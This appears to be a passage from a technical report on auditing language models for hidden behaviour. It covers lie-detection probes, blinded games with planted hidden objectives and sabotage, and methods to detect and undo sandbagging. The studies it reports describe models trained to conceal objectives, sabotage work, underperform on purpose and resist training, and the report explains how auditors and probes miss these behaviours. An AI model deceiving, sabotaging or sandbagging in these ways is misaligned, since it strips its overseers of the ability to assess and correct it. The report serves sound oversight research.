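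Cooney and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies cleared. For a probe like the one from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, the median fell from 0.85 on prompted lies to 0.52 on these models, close to the 0.5 expected from random guessing. AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, so a badly placed threshold caused some of the failure. Cooney and colleagues also trained a new kind of probe on activations recorded as a model answers the question "did you lie?". Its balanced accuracy fell from 0.81 to 0.65.

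A separate language model that read the suspect model's written reasoning scored highest, at 0.82. But the researchers had kept only examples in which that reasoning revealed the hidden belief, which gave this method an advantage. None of the models had been trained to evade the detectors, so a developer who trained one to do so could presumably lower the scores.

Some low scores in this field may reflect bad labels. A model trained to say something false might come to represent it as true, or repeat it without representing the truth, and in either case there is no lie to detect. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of models built to conceal things and found little evidence that most held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. Hopkins and colleagues changed about a quarter of their labels after a second check.

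### What activations add to a transcript

An auditor can also look for lies by having another language model read the conversation, which requires only black-box access. In 2025, Parrack and colleagues compared such monitors with and without probes. According to Goyal and colleagues' summary, the white-box methods did only slightly better.

Cadenza Labs' *Aletheia's Quest* (2026), a contest held in July, allows a comparison between more heavily optimised black-box and white-box lie detectors. Teams accessed the models through a remote service and needed no GPUs of their own. EleutherAI, an AI research group, led both tracks for most of the month and reached an AUROC of 0.926 with black-box access and 0.945 with white-box access. A team that overtook it on the last day reached roughly 0.95 and 0.97. These scores come from a validation leaderboard that teams could use to improve their methods.

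EleutherAI's black-box detector used a small trusted model as a judge. The judge answered the user's question from its own knowledge, broke the suspect model's reply into factual claims, and assessed whether any were false or misleading. This works best on lies that the judge can check. EleutherAI doubts that a weaker judge could handle disputes about evidence or judgement, and a reply can also mislead by leaving things out.

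The white-box version mainly added a second judgment, from the suspect model itself. EleutherAI showed the model its own conversation, asked whether its reply had been honest, and used the probabilities it gave to "yes" and "no". An API that returns log-probabilities could supply these, so much of the gain may not require the weights. EleutherAI used an activation probe only when the model had used tools and the judge found no factual claims to check.

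Simple probes performed inconsistently in the contest. The organisers' three baseline probes averaged between 0.57 and 0.64 on the leaderboard's datasets, below their baseline judge's 0.76. But Al Zami and colleagues later tested a standard probe on eight of the ten held-out datasets, and its average of 0.784 would have placed it fifth among 30 published entries.

A judge also can't detect some lies from the text. In one setting of Liars' Bench, the reply "I do not know the answer" may be honest or a lie, depending on whether the model can answer the question. Al Zami and colleagues looked for a direction in the activations that separates questions a model can answer from questions nobody can. On Llama replies with exactly this wording, the direction scored 0.79, while random directions rarely scored above 0.73. It worked better on Mistral and only slightly better than random directions on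 Qwen. It failed on Gemma, although they had only 34 lies to test it on.

### Probes on the reference budget

Goyal and colleagues count only the size of the probe as compute, so they didn't measure what an auditor gains from more GPU time, which the auditor could use for new examples, longer tests or fine-tuning. They also didn't test any access beyond reading activations, such as gradients, altered activations, the weights themselves or fine-tuning. The study therefore compares an auditor who sees only outputs with one who can also read activations. It can't show how much the full-compute auditor gains over the one with a single server.

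The reported GPU time confirms that probes need little compute. Recording the activations for about 20,800 training and test transcripts across the four models took 2.4 GPU-hours, and the new types of lie took another 4.9. The 71,680 probe-training runs took 458 GPU-hours, mostly on older and slower chips. The total is about 17% of the reference budget, and an auditor would need only a tiny fraction of the training runs.

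Labelled examples are harder to get than GPU time. Hopkins and colleagues collected about 200,000 across 12 settings. If each example took five short replies from the 70-billion-parameter model, generating that many would use about 3% of the reference budget, not counting the work of checking the labels. How much the variety would help is less clear. Hopkins and colleagues found that training on more types of lie didn't improve their fine-tuned detectors' performance on new types. Al Zami and colleagues had better results with probes on Llama, where training on five datasets gave an average of 0.85 on the one left out, compared with 0.73 for probes trained on a single dataset.

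An auditor with the weights can also try every layer. Al Zami and colleagues' standard probe had an AUROC of 0.11 at layer 20 and 0.94 at layer 40 when tested on Llama's denials of knowledge. A developer who offered activations from only one layer could, even by accident, choose one that makes the probe useless. Even at layer 40, the probe caught none of the 139 lies when its threshold was set to flag 1% of ordinary replies. AUROC measures only how well a probe ranks replies, so a high score doesn't guarantee that the probe will catch lies at a given threshold.

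Even with a well-placed threshold, an auditor still has many replies to check. When Al Zami and colleagues allowed 1% false alarms within each dataset, none of their six detectors caught more than 47% of the lies on any of the four models. Suppose 10 of 10,000 replies are lies. A detector with a 1% false alarm rate that caught 47% of lies would flag about 100 honest replies and 5 lies, and miss the other 5 lies. The auditor could then ask the model each of the 105 questions that led to a flagged reply several times in neutral conditions, and look for answers that contradict that reply.

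## Blinded games in which auditors search for planted behaviour

Blinded auditing games test whether auditors can find a flaw without being told what it is, whereas the lie-detection probes were used to detect one known kind of fault. One team trains a model to have a secret objective or habit, and usually to conceal it. Another team receives the model and some tools and has to discover the secret. Since the first team knows the answer, researchers can score the auditors and compare their methods.

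### A model that exploited its reward model

In March 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic published *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, which describes a game that later researchers have reused several times. The audited model was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that tried to get high scores from its reward model, a second model that rates replies during training in place of humans.

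*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model acquired this objective. The model first trained on invented documents about a University of Oxford paper, which listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share. These included a liking for chocolate in recipes and a dislike of advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of the preferences and to conceal that it was doing so. To win, an auditor has to discover the objective behind the behaviour, and not only a symptom such as chocolate in an omelette recipe.

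Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues report in *AuditBench* (2026) that three of the four human teams won. Goyal and colleagues report that a team with the weights and the training data found the planted objective, while the team limited to an API did not.

The API team's failure is weak evidence that the weights matter. If access had made no difference and one team was going to fail, there was a one in four chance that it would be the API team. The comparison also combines access to the weights with access to the training data, and an auditor with the training data could have found the Oxford documents without looking at the weights.

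### Separating the weights from the training data

Human auditors can't replay a game once they know the answer, so Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (July 2025) tests an AI investigator instead. This is a language model that prompts the model being audited, uses auditing tools and writes a report. It solved the Marks game in 13% of runs. Investigators often stuck to an early idea, and when a program ran many of them in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. The researchers had also used this game to develop the investigator, so these rates may overstate how well it would do on a new model.

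The winning runs depended on training-data search and interpretability tools, especially a sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE is a network that rewrites each set of activations as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Each entry, or feature, ideally corresponds to something a person can name, such as chocolate in recipes.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the investigators succeeded with a sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on the suspect model's training data but failed with one whose training text left out the Oxford documents. The successful SAE may have worked mainly as a complicated way to search for incriminating data. An auditor who receives only the weights would not have the suspect model's training data.

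Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then repeated the game using tools trained only on generic text. One of these was a natural language autoencoder (NLA), made from two copies of the suspect model. The first copy turns an activation into a short written explanation, and the second tries to reconstruct the activation from the explanation alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstructions, which the researchers measure as

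fraction explained = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance from the mean activation)

Always guessing the mean activation gives 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1. The NLAs in the study reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that investigators who had a model's weights but not its training data found its hidden objective 12% to 15% of the time when they used a natural language autoencoder (NLA). Those with other tools, including a sparse autoencoder, succeeded less than 3% of the time. In a typical success, the investigator got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, then read NLA explanations that described this as a known reward-model bias.

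A real outside auditor might do worse because they wouldn't know which layer to choose for the NLA. The researchers placed it at a layer where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias. When an NLA was placed at a later layer, its output included some of the model's odd habits but never reward models. The researchers had also extended the grading rules to credit evidence from the model's internals, which earlier rules had undervalued.

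Investigators who could search only the pretraining text often found the Oxford documents almost immediately. Those who could search all the training data did worse, because they expected the problem to come from the later stages of training and spent their time searching the data from those stages.

### Fifty-six suspects and thirteen sets of tools

A tool that works on one planted behaviour may fail on another. For AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 test models from Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. These include favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, inventing citations about AI safety, and giving Anthropic researchers only positive feedback.

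The researchers planted each behaviour by fine-tuning the model either on conversations that displayed it or on 40,000 invented documents that described it. They also trained the models not to confess, using one of two methods. The milder method showed the model example replies that did not reveal the behaviour. The stronger method, Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), also penalised replies that confessed. The researchers made one suspect for each combination of behaviour, planting method and concealment training.

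The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, wrote about 25,000 tokens per run and then made ten guesses. A run succeeded if any guess matched the planted behaviour. The researchers ran it 16 times on each suspect with each of 13 tool configurations, for 896 runs per configuration. One configuration allowed only ordinary chat, and each of the others added one tool.

Three of the tools change how the auditor gets text from the model. In raw text completion, the model continues text that has no chat formatting. With a prefilled reply, the auditor writes the first words of the model's answer. With a simulated user turn, the model writes the user's next message. In the scaffolded versions of these tools, a helper model generates up to 100 varied prompts at a time.

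| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success over all 56 suspects |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Scaffolded raw text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded simulated user turns | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilled replies | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without scaffolding | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Records of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Altering activations to encourage honesty | 22.3% |

The five white-box tools helped mainly with suspects that had learned from documents and received the milder concealment training. On that group, they averaged 46.9%, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. On suspects that had learned from conversations and received the same concealment training, they averaged 34.4%, compared with 33.5% for chat alone. On the KTO suspects, they averaged between 3 and 4 percentage points below chat.

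Text completion also succeeded mostly on the document-trained suspects. It found the behaviour in 86.6% of runs on those with milder concealment training and 82.6% on those with KTO. Its overall rate was 58.0%, which implies an average of about 31% on the other half of the suspects. A model fine-tuned on documents about its own behaviour may write more such documents when it continues raw text. On the hardest group, trained on conversations with KTO, nine of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone and none beat it by more than 2.1 points.

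These percentages also reflect lenient scoring, because a run with nine wrong guesses and one right one counts as a success. All 56 models tested had a planted behaviour, so the scores don't measure how often an investigator would report one in a model that has none.

### When good evidence doesn't help the investigator

Some tools produced useful evidence without improving the investigator's results, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. One cause was that investigators underused the tools. In two thirds of runs where they had text completion without scaffolding, they never tried it. When they could prefill replies, they often chose words the model would probably have written anyway. The scaffolded versions produced a large batch of varied examples in a single call, which probably explains much of their advantage.

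Other tools misled investigators. Models whose activations had been altered to encourage honesty often reported faults they didn't have. Investigators who read summaries of the automated test conversations questioned the suspect model only about a third as often as those who had chat alone. Half of them used these questions to test ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation.

Investigators can also misinterpret the right evidence. One suspect cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the given test cases. Investigators saw SAE features for the format of competitive programming problems, but responded with general questions about coding and puzzles. Another suspect became much more enthusiastic as conversations went on. Investigators mistook this for flattery, even though the summaries described it directly.

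When an investigator did follow up, the tools could make a large difference. Using chat alone, the investigator identified one document-trained suspect's bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs. It succeeded in 8 runs with an SAE and in 14 with an activation oracle, a model that answers questions about another model's activations. Scaffolded text completion and prefilling each led to success in 15.

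These failures partly reflect the limited skill of the investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that Anthropic released in 2025. A stronger investigator might get more from the same evidence, and the ranking of tools could change.

### Does holding the weights add little?

Having the weights can help an auditor use even the three best tools in AuditBench, which count as black-box because they use only the text that the model writes. These tools require more than an ordinary chat interface. Someone running the weights controls every token of the input, so they can leave out the chat formatting, start the model's reply or insert the marker that opens a user's turn. An API provider can withhold all of these options.

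Sheshadri and colleagues describe their chat-only configuration as similar to what most language-model APIs allow. On that basis, an auditor with a typical API would reach 35.5%, and one who ran the weights could reach 58.0% without examining activations. The difference comes from control over the input, which a developer could also provide through an API. An auditor who can't get the weights should therefore ask for raw text completion, prefilled replies and simulated user turns.

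These methods need very little compute. In a scaffolded call with 100 prompts, the suspect produces at most 12,800 tokens, which takes about 18 GPU-seconds for a 70-billion-parameter model. The investigator and the helper model need additional compute.

None of AuditBench's 13 configurations subtracts a trusted base model or fine-tunes the suspect, though an auditor with the weights can also do both. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried a method based on fine-tuning. They trained about 600 variants of Llama 3.3 70B with known behaviours, then trained a single LoRA adapter that makes each variant describe its own behaviour. An auditor can attach this adapter to a new fine-tune of the same base model and ask the model about any unusual behaviours.

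Investigators with the adapter succeeded on 59% of AuditBench runs, compared with 53% for the next-best tool and 44% for the best earlier white-box tool. The lead over text completion is uncertain because text completion scores 58.0% in the corrected version of AuditBench. The adapter also tends to report behaviours from its own training that the suspect doesn't have. On a copy of the reward-model suspect, it revealed 16 of the 52 preferences, compared with 2 for the unmodified model, but it never revealed the objective that connected them.

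### What interpretability tools cost to build

An auditor can use some of the AuditBench tools with little setup. The logit lens, which needs no training, applies the model's final output step to an intermediate layer to show which tokens rank highest at that layer. An auditor can also compute a steering vector from only a few runs on contrasting prompts, then add it to the activations to push the model towards some behaviour.

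Activation oracles need only a little training. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) inserts the suspect model's activations into a prompt for a fine-tuned copy of the base model and asks a question in plain language. The oracles were trained on about a million examples with known answers, such as whether a film review was positive or which words came before a given passage. Training took 10 H100-hours for an 8-billion-parameter model and 90 H200-hours for Llama 3.3 70B. The larger job would cost about $540 at AWS's reserved price for H200s.

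A test of the oracles used models that gave hints about a secret word but had learned never to say it. The oracles named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. However, their answers are often wrong and don't indicate uncertainty.

NLAs take much more compute. The main training stage for Gemma-3-27B took 1.5 days on 16 H100s, or 576 GPU-hours. If compute grows in proportion to model size, a 70-billion-parameter model would take about 1,500 GPU-hours, more than half the reference budget. Fully training two copies of a model that size also wouldn't fit in one server's memory. Using a finished NLA takes less compute, although it writes about 500 tokens for every activation it explains. Explaining every token of a 10,000-token transcript would take about 2 GPU-hours with a 70-billion-parameter model.

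| Tool | Training cost | Ready-made versions |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | None | Not needed |
| Steering vector | A few prompts | Auditors compute one for each suspect |
| Sparse autoencoder | About 100 GPU-hours to collect activations from a billion tokens at 70 billion parameters, plus the training itself | Goodfire's, for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B |
| Activation oracle | 90 H200-hours at 70 billion parameters | For three open models, including Llama 3.3 70B |
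| Natural language autoencoder | 576 H100-hours at 27 billion parameters, for the main stage | For several open models |
| Introspection adapter | At least 3,600 GPU-hours if each of 600 variants takes as long as the LoRA run in the compute estimates | For the base models in the study |

Ready-made tools help most with fine-tunes of popular open models. An auditor who receives an unreleased model has to build the tools or ask the developer for them. One server is enough to build an activation oracle, but not an introspection adapter, unless much smaller training sets would work.

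The written explanations also need checking. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), another model tried to pick out the true explanation of an activation from alternatives. It chose correctly in all 320 comparisons when the alternatives explained other activations, but only 56% to 64% of the time when they were fluent versions of the true explanation containing one to four false claims. Guessing would give 50%. More training may not solve this. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) found that long training runs could lower performance on some auditing tasks, although its changes to the method reduced the number of false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give more weight to themes that recur at several tokens than to specific details, and check them by other methods.

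### Innocent models and flaws that nobody planted

A game that includes benign models can also test for false accusations. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, gave an auditor five versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Three had learned to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and two were benign. An automated agent first produced about 2,100 test transcripts. The human auditor, who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits, then classified all five correctly within two hours. Random guessing would get all five right one time in 32.

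The agent's own report and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Its transcripts contained clear sabotage by the other two, but the agent lost this evidence when it summarised thousands of conversations, many of which showed other odd behaviour. The human found it by reading the transcripts that scored highest for concerning or bizarre behaviour.

The auditor missed at least one incriminating result that ordinary chat alone would not have produced. When prompted outside its usual assistant role, one saboteur model completed "The next time I'm deployed" with a plan to insert vulnerabilities and backdoors.

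The saboteurs were not trained to hide their behaviour or to act differently when they recognised a test, but a real model might do both. Anthropic's NLA explanations showed signs that Claude Opus 4.6 recognised a test on 26% of problems in the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, compared with less than 1% of ordinary user conversations.

Auditors in these games also have hints that a real auditor lacks. They know that there may be something to find, and sometimes what kind of thing it is. *Distill to Detect* (2026) used the AuditBench investigator to search for planted preferences, such as a liking for owls or Fanta, and told it to look for a bias without naming the subject.

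Planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that arise in ordinary training. The AuditBench models are narrow fine-tunes, and Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that such training changes a small and readable part of a model's activations. A habit that develops over months of varied training could change them more diffusely. On the other hand, the AuditBench models were explicitly trained not to confess, and a model with an accidental flaw would normally lack that training.

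An experiment by Shenoy and colleagues shows how much a clean base model can matter. Their adapter correctly described two planted behaviours in 22% and 26% of replies when the behaviour was new to the model, but in 8% and 10% when it was already present in the model from which they made all the training variants. An auditor examining a model trained from scratch is closer to the second situation.

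Researchers have also found flaws that nobody planted. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. NLA explanations suggested that the model had inferred the user's first language was Russian, which led Anthropic to find training examples with translated prompts but untranslated replies. Sheshadri and colleagues found an unintended flaw in AuditBench when a language model reviewed 11,060 investigation transcripts. Some models trained with KTO finished their replies and then invented the user's next message. About 11% of the KTO training pairs had a user's message where the model's reply should have been. The researchers corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated the experiments. An outside auditor with the weights could have found either symptom, but would have needed the training data to confirm its cause.

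## Fine-tuning a model to reveal concealed ability

Most auditing games test whether an auditor can find something a model does, whereas a capability-ceiling claim is about something the model supposedly can't do. A low score on chemistry questions is weak evidence for such a claim, because the auditor may have prompted the model badly or the model may be sandbagging.

Besides trying more prompts, an auditor with the weights can fine-tune the model on a few correct answers, to chemistry questions for example, and then test it on different questions. If the score jumps after a handful of training steps, the model probably had most of the ability already, because a few examples can't teach much chemistry. An auditor with only an API can't do this unless the developer offers fine-tuning.

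*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between exhibiting a capability and possessing one. A model possesses a capability if some reasonable prompt brings it out, and a reasonable prompt is one that doesn't supply the capability itself. Asking a model to translate a French word as a professional would is reasonable, but pasting a French–English dictionary into the prompt is not. This definition excludes abilities that only fine-tuning brings out, which also matter once other people can download the weights.

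### Password-locked models

To find out whether an elicitation method works, researchers need models whose hidden ability they already know. Greenblatt and colleagues made such models by training them to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to answer like a much weaker model when it didn't. The researchers could use the password to measure the model's real ability, then try to recover that ability without it. A natural measure of success is

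fraction recovered = (score after elicitation − locked score) / (score with password − locked score)

If a locked model scores 20% without its password and 60% with it, then fine-tuning that raises the 20% to 50% has recovered three quarters of the hidden ability.

The locked models had about 7 billion parameters, and their tasks included programming, mathematics, criticism of faulty code and the general-knowledge test MMLU. On tasks with long written answers, training on a single correct demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. MMLU took a few hundred examples, perhaps because its single-letter answers give the model little to learn from. Training on one kind of problem also unlocked other kinds, including some locked with a different password.

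The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. Models unlocked with demonstrations from Llama 7B, an older and weaker model, outperformed Llama 7B but often scored far below what they scored with the password. More demonstrations of the same quality didn't close the gap.

Hofstätter and colleagues extended this design in *The Elicitation Game* (2025), using locked models that were harder to unlock. According to *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026), the 2025 study found that fine-tuning brought out the hidden ability, but adding a steering vector to the activations did not. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (November 2026) still described fine-tuning on correct demonstrations as a strong approach and the most widely adopted one.

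### The sandbagging game

In all these experiments, the researchers knew which models were hiding something. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) withheld this information from the auditors. At the UK AI Security Institute, a red team of three or four people prepared five models, and a blue team of similar size had to work out which were sandbagging and on which tests.

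The two sandbagging models, Cedar and Oak, were versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Cedar underperformed on many kinds of task, and Oak only on hacking exercises. The three benign models, Baobab, Maple and Yew, came from other base models. Some of the five had harmless quirks, such as switching languages mid-reasoning, so the blue team couldn't treat odd behavior as proof of sandbagging. The team also had a small model for comparison, Llama 3.1 8B, which it knew to be benign.

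In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours and could not train the models. It read transcripts, tried different prompts and ran lie-detection probes. It classified only one of the five models correctly. It accused all three benign models and judged only Cedar fit to deploy. In the second phase, it had another 80 person-hours and could fine-tune the models on correct demonstrations, and it classified two correctly.

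The table shows the probability of sandbagging that the blue team gave each model. To win, the team had to give at least 90% to each sandbagging model and no more than 50% to each benign one.

| Model | Truth | Without training | With training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbags on many tasks | 25% (wrong) | 96% (right) |
| Oak | Sandbags on hacking exercises | 93% (right) | 49% (wrong) |
| Baobab | Benign | 92% (wrong) | 92% (wrong) |
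| Maple | Benign | 91% (wrong) | 49% (right) |
| Yew | Benign | 95% (wrong) | 95% (wrong) |

Guessing by coin toss would get 2.5 of the five models right on average. Five models and one blue team are too few to estimate how often auditors would succeed, and Taylor and colleagues give no estimate. They also suspect that the team exaggerated its probabilities to meet the winning conditions.

The second-phase score understates what training could do, because the blue team ran out of time. It never trained any model on a correct hacking exercise and never trained Yew at all. After the game, the researchers trained Oak on one correct exercise, and its score rose from 28% to 64%. Taylor and colleagues believe this would have persuaded the blue team that Oak was sandbagging. But Taylor and colleagues already knew which models were sandbagging, and a team that didn't know might have read the result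 differently.

An auditor's expectations can make a benign model look suspicious. Yew was a copy of the benign comparison model with 300 inactive layers added, which brought it to 73 billion parameters. The blue team expected a model of that size to do better, so it found Yew's ordinary mistakes suspicious. Comparing Yew's weights with those of the small model would probably have revealed the copying in minutes, but the rules barred the team from trying to work out which models the five came from.

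### Removing sandbagging and detecting it

Training on one correct demonstration restored full performance in both sandbagging models. For each test, the researchers chose a question that the suspect model usually got wrong and the stronger Claude Opus 4 got right. They trained the suspect model repeatedly on Claude's answer, then measured its score on the whole test. Some benign models also improved.

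| Model and test | Before training | After one demonstration | With password |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar, reasoning puzzles | 75% | 92% | 90% |
| Cedar, hacking exercises | 31% | 59% | 58% |
| Cedar, difficult science questions | 37% | 54% | 45% |
| Oak, hacking exercises | 28% | 64% | 41% |
| Baobab (benign), difficult science questions | 55% | 65% | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B (benign), reasoning puzzles | 61% | 71% | – |
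| Baobab (benign), tic-tac-toe | 28% | 98% | – |
| Maple (benign), tic-tac-toe | 5% | 59% | – |

After fine-tuning, every sandbagging model scored at or above its password score, so an auditor would not have underestimated it. An auditor who only wants to know what a model can do doesn't need to know why the first score was low.

Deciding whether a model was sandbagging is harder. Two benign models gained 10 percentage points on ordinary tests, and no simple cut-off separates such gains from the recovery of concealed ability. The size of the gain is also a poor measure of how much ability a model concealed. Oak gained 36 points, while its password restored 13.

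The tic-tac-toe results show how a gain can reflect something the model has just learned. The opponent always made the same replies, so a model could win every game by copying the moves in the demonstration. The blue team had already seen a similar jump when it put a winning game in Maple's prompt, and took the jump as strong evidence of sandbagging.

Part of the gain may also come from how the researchers chose the trained model. They saved five versions during training and kept the one with the highest test score. Suppose training had no effect and each version's score had an independent random error with a standard deviation of 3 points. The best of the five would still appear to have gained about 3.5 points on average. An auditor can avoid this bias by using half of the questions to choose a version and the other half to measure its score.

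Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers train a model on the test task before measuring its dangerous capabilities, which removes both deliberate underperformance and ordinary failures of elicitation. They still want better ways to detect sandbagging, and a developer who catches a model doing it would presumably want to know where else it does so.

Restoring a model's performance on one test may not restore it on others. After training on a science question, Cedar also gained 17 points on hacking exercises and 41 on tic-tac-toe, but Oak's score on hacking exercises didn't improve after training on other tests. An auditor worried about one ability therefore has to train the model on that ability. General training to stop the models refusing harmful requests didn't improve either sandbagging model's performance, although it had worked in some earlier studies.

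*An empirical study of methods for SFTing opaque reasoning* reports a related problem with models instructed to underperform. Training restored their scores, but only because it made them worse at following those instructions in general, not because it gave them an aversion to sandbagging.

### The cost on one server

The training itself costs almost nothing. Taylor and colleagues ran up to 64 passes over one transcript. For a transcript of 2,000 tokens, that comes to 128,000 tokens, and fine-tuning with LoRA takes about 4N operations per token for a model with N parameters:

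4 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.28 × 10^5) = 3.6 × 10^16 operations

At 40% of an H100's maximum speed, this takes about 90 GPU-seconds. Loading the model probably takes longer.

Most of the computation goes into testing the results. The auditor has to score the original model and the five versions saved during training. If each one writes 500 answers of 1,000 tokens, the total is 3 million tokens, or about 1.2 GPU-hours ($8 at the AWS price). A set of 78 hacking exercises, the number used in the game, would take about 21 GPU-hours ($144) if each attempt used 115,000 tokens. The reference budget would cover 50 such agent tests, which would take about 1,050 GPU-hours.

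Taylor and colleagues used eight H200s because they needed the memory. An auditor with eight H100s could use LoRA, as several later sandbagging studies do, though it may recover less of the concealed ability than full fine-tuning.

Auditors are likely to run out of time before they run out of computing power. The blue team spent 80 hours on training work, or 16 hours per model, and didn't finish. Auditors have to find a correct demonstration for each test, adjust the training settings for each model by hand, and get the software for agent tasks to work. A single auditor working full-time for two weeks has about 80 hours for the whole audit.

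### Noise and changes to activations

In model tampering, an evaluator changes a model's weights or activations to see what else it can do. Fine-tuning is one form of it, and so is the steering that Zhong and Raghunathan used to recover supposedly deleted biology knowledge.

The simplest kind of tampering adds random noise to the weights. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (2024) found that ordinary models got steadily worse as the noise increased, while sandbagging models often improved before they got worse. The auditor doesn't need correct answers for training, but still needs a test with known answers to see the improvement.

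Taylor and colleagues tried the same idea on Cedar and Oak after the game and found it unreliable. They divided the best score at any noise level by the score without noise. The ratio averaged 1.09 on tasks where the models were sandbagging and 1.04 where they weren't. Because the ratio uses the best of many noisy runs, it will tend to exceed 1 even for an honest model. It also rose similarly when the researchers supplied the password, so adding noise seems to reveal that a model is underperforming but not whether it is sandbagging.

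More precise changes have worked better. Le and colleagues set one component of a model's activations to the value found in an honest reference. On 11 password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, this recovered 94% to 101% of the hidden performance, about as much as fine-tuning. Changing the component they identified using school science questions also restored withheld knowledge on a test of hazardous subjects. But the component differed depending on whether prompting, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning had caused the sandbagging, and an auditor may not know which of these to look for.

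All these methods require the weights, and *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) points out that anyone who has the weights can already bring out hidden capabilities by fine-tuning. Changing activations may be more useful for detection. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability* reports that its interventions revealed hidden ability with little effect on honest models' accuracy. If this result holds in a blinded game, auditors would have a test with fewer false alarms than training on a demonstration.

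### Tasks nobody can demonstrate

Training on demonstrations requires a person or model that can produce them. The blue team could use answers from Claude Opus 4 because it was stronger than the models under examination. An auditor examining the world's most capable model has no stronger model to use. Experts can write answers to exam questions, but an open research problem may have no known correct answer to imitate.

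Human demonstrations can also hold a model back. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* notes that AI agents working on RE-Bench's research-engineering tasks checked their scores about eight times as often as human experts did. A model might do worse by imitating a human than by using a strategy suited to its own strengths. Taylor and colleagues add that another model's demonstrations could disrupt the reasoning style a reasoning model has developed.

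Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own answers instead of demonstrations. A grader scores the answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Greenblatt and colleagues found that even simple versions of this method recovered most of the hidden performance, provided the model was first trained on demonstrations that weren't too poor.

The method can only reinforce good answers that the model produces. Suppose training includes 256,000 attempts. If a good answer appears once in a thousand attempts, the model will produce about 256 of them. If it appears once in a million, there is a 77% chance that the model will produce none.

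*Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) showed that resistance to reinforcement learning is a practical concern, because some of the models built to resist it did. Training on correct examples still recovered their ability, and ten steps raised one model's accuracy from 80% to 98%. In another experiment, a smaller model wrote the examples and the researchers kept only the good ones. Recovery took 80 to 100 steps. An auditor who can check answers may therefore not need a stronger model to write them.

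Reinforcement learning also takes far more compute than training on one demonstration. With 500 training steps, 512 answers per step and 2,000 tokens per answer, a 70-billion-parameter model would generate 512 million tokens. Generating them would take about 200 GPU-hours and training on them with LoRA another 100, together 11% of the reference budget. If the answers were agent runs of 115,000 tokens, the same training would take about 17,000 GPU-hours, more than six times the budget. This is one case where an auditor with full compute has a clear advantage over one with a single server.

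Neither kind of training is reliable when people can't recognise a good answer. Redwood Research warns that training may then teach a model to exploit the graders' mistakes. Graders can partly compensate by spending more time, for example a week checking what an agent wrote in five minutes. Otherwise, an auditor has to train on tasks with answers that people can check and hope that the effect carries over to the other tasks, which it did for Cedar but not for Oak.

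### Planted and natural sandbagging

The main objection to these experiments is that planted sandbagging may be easier to undo than sandbagging that a model developed on its own. Researchers plant it with a short period of training, so it is not surprising that another short period can remove it. Jang and colleagues call their recovery results "encouraging but expected" for this reason.

A model that sandbagged in pursuit of a goal might also adapt to the auditor's methods. Taylor and colleagues describe how such a model could perform well whenever it recognises training, leaving nothing to correct, and continue to underperform elsewhere. Fine-tuning would then raise its score only on tasks that resembled the training examples. Jang and colleagues found that current frontier models sometimes reason explicitly about holding back during training if they have enough information about the training,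 but are less likely to act on that reasoning.

Natural sandbagging could be easier to catch in other ways. Cedar and Oak were trained directly on when to underperform, so they did not have to reason about it. A model without such training might have to work out which tests to fail and how badly, and an auditor might see this in its written reasoning. The blue team did better in a practice game, where one of the sandbagging models had learned from examples written under instructions to underperform and sometimes made obviously deliberate mistakes.

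Researchers have responded to the objection by making examples that are harder to undo. In *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) found that brief training undid most earlier examples. The model they built to resist such training lasted longer, but training eventually undid it too.

So far, enough training has usually defeated planted sandbagging, but the amount needed has grown as researchers have tried harder to make models resist it. Examples of unplanted sandbagging are rare. *Noise Injection* reports one unmodified model that underperformed without being instructed to, but one case is too little to show how well fine-tuning would work on natural sandbagging. A failed attempt to elicit an ability should count for less if the auditor has reason to think the model could resist training.

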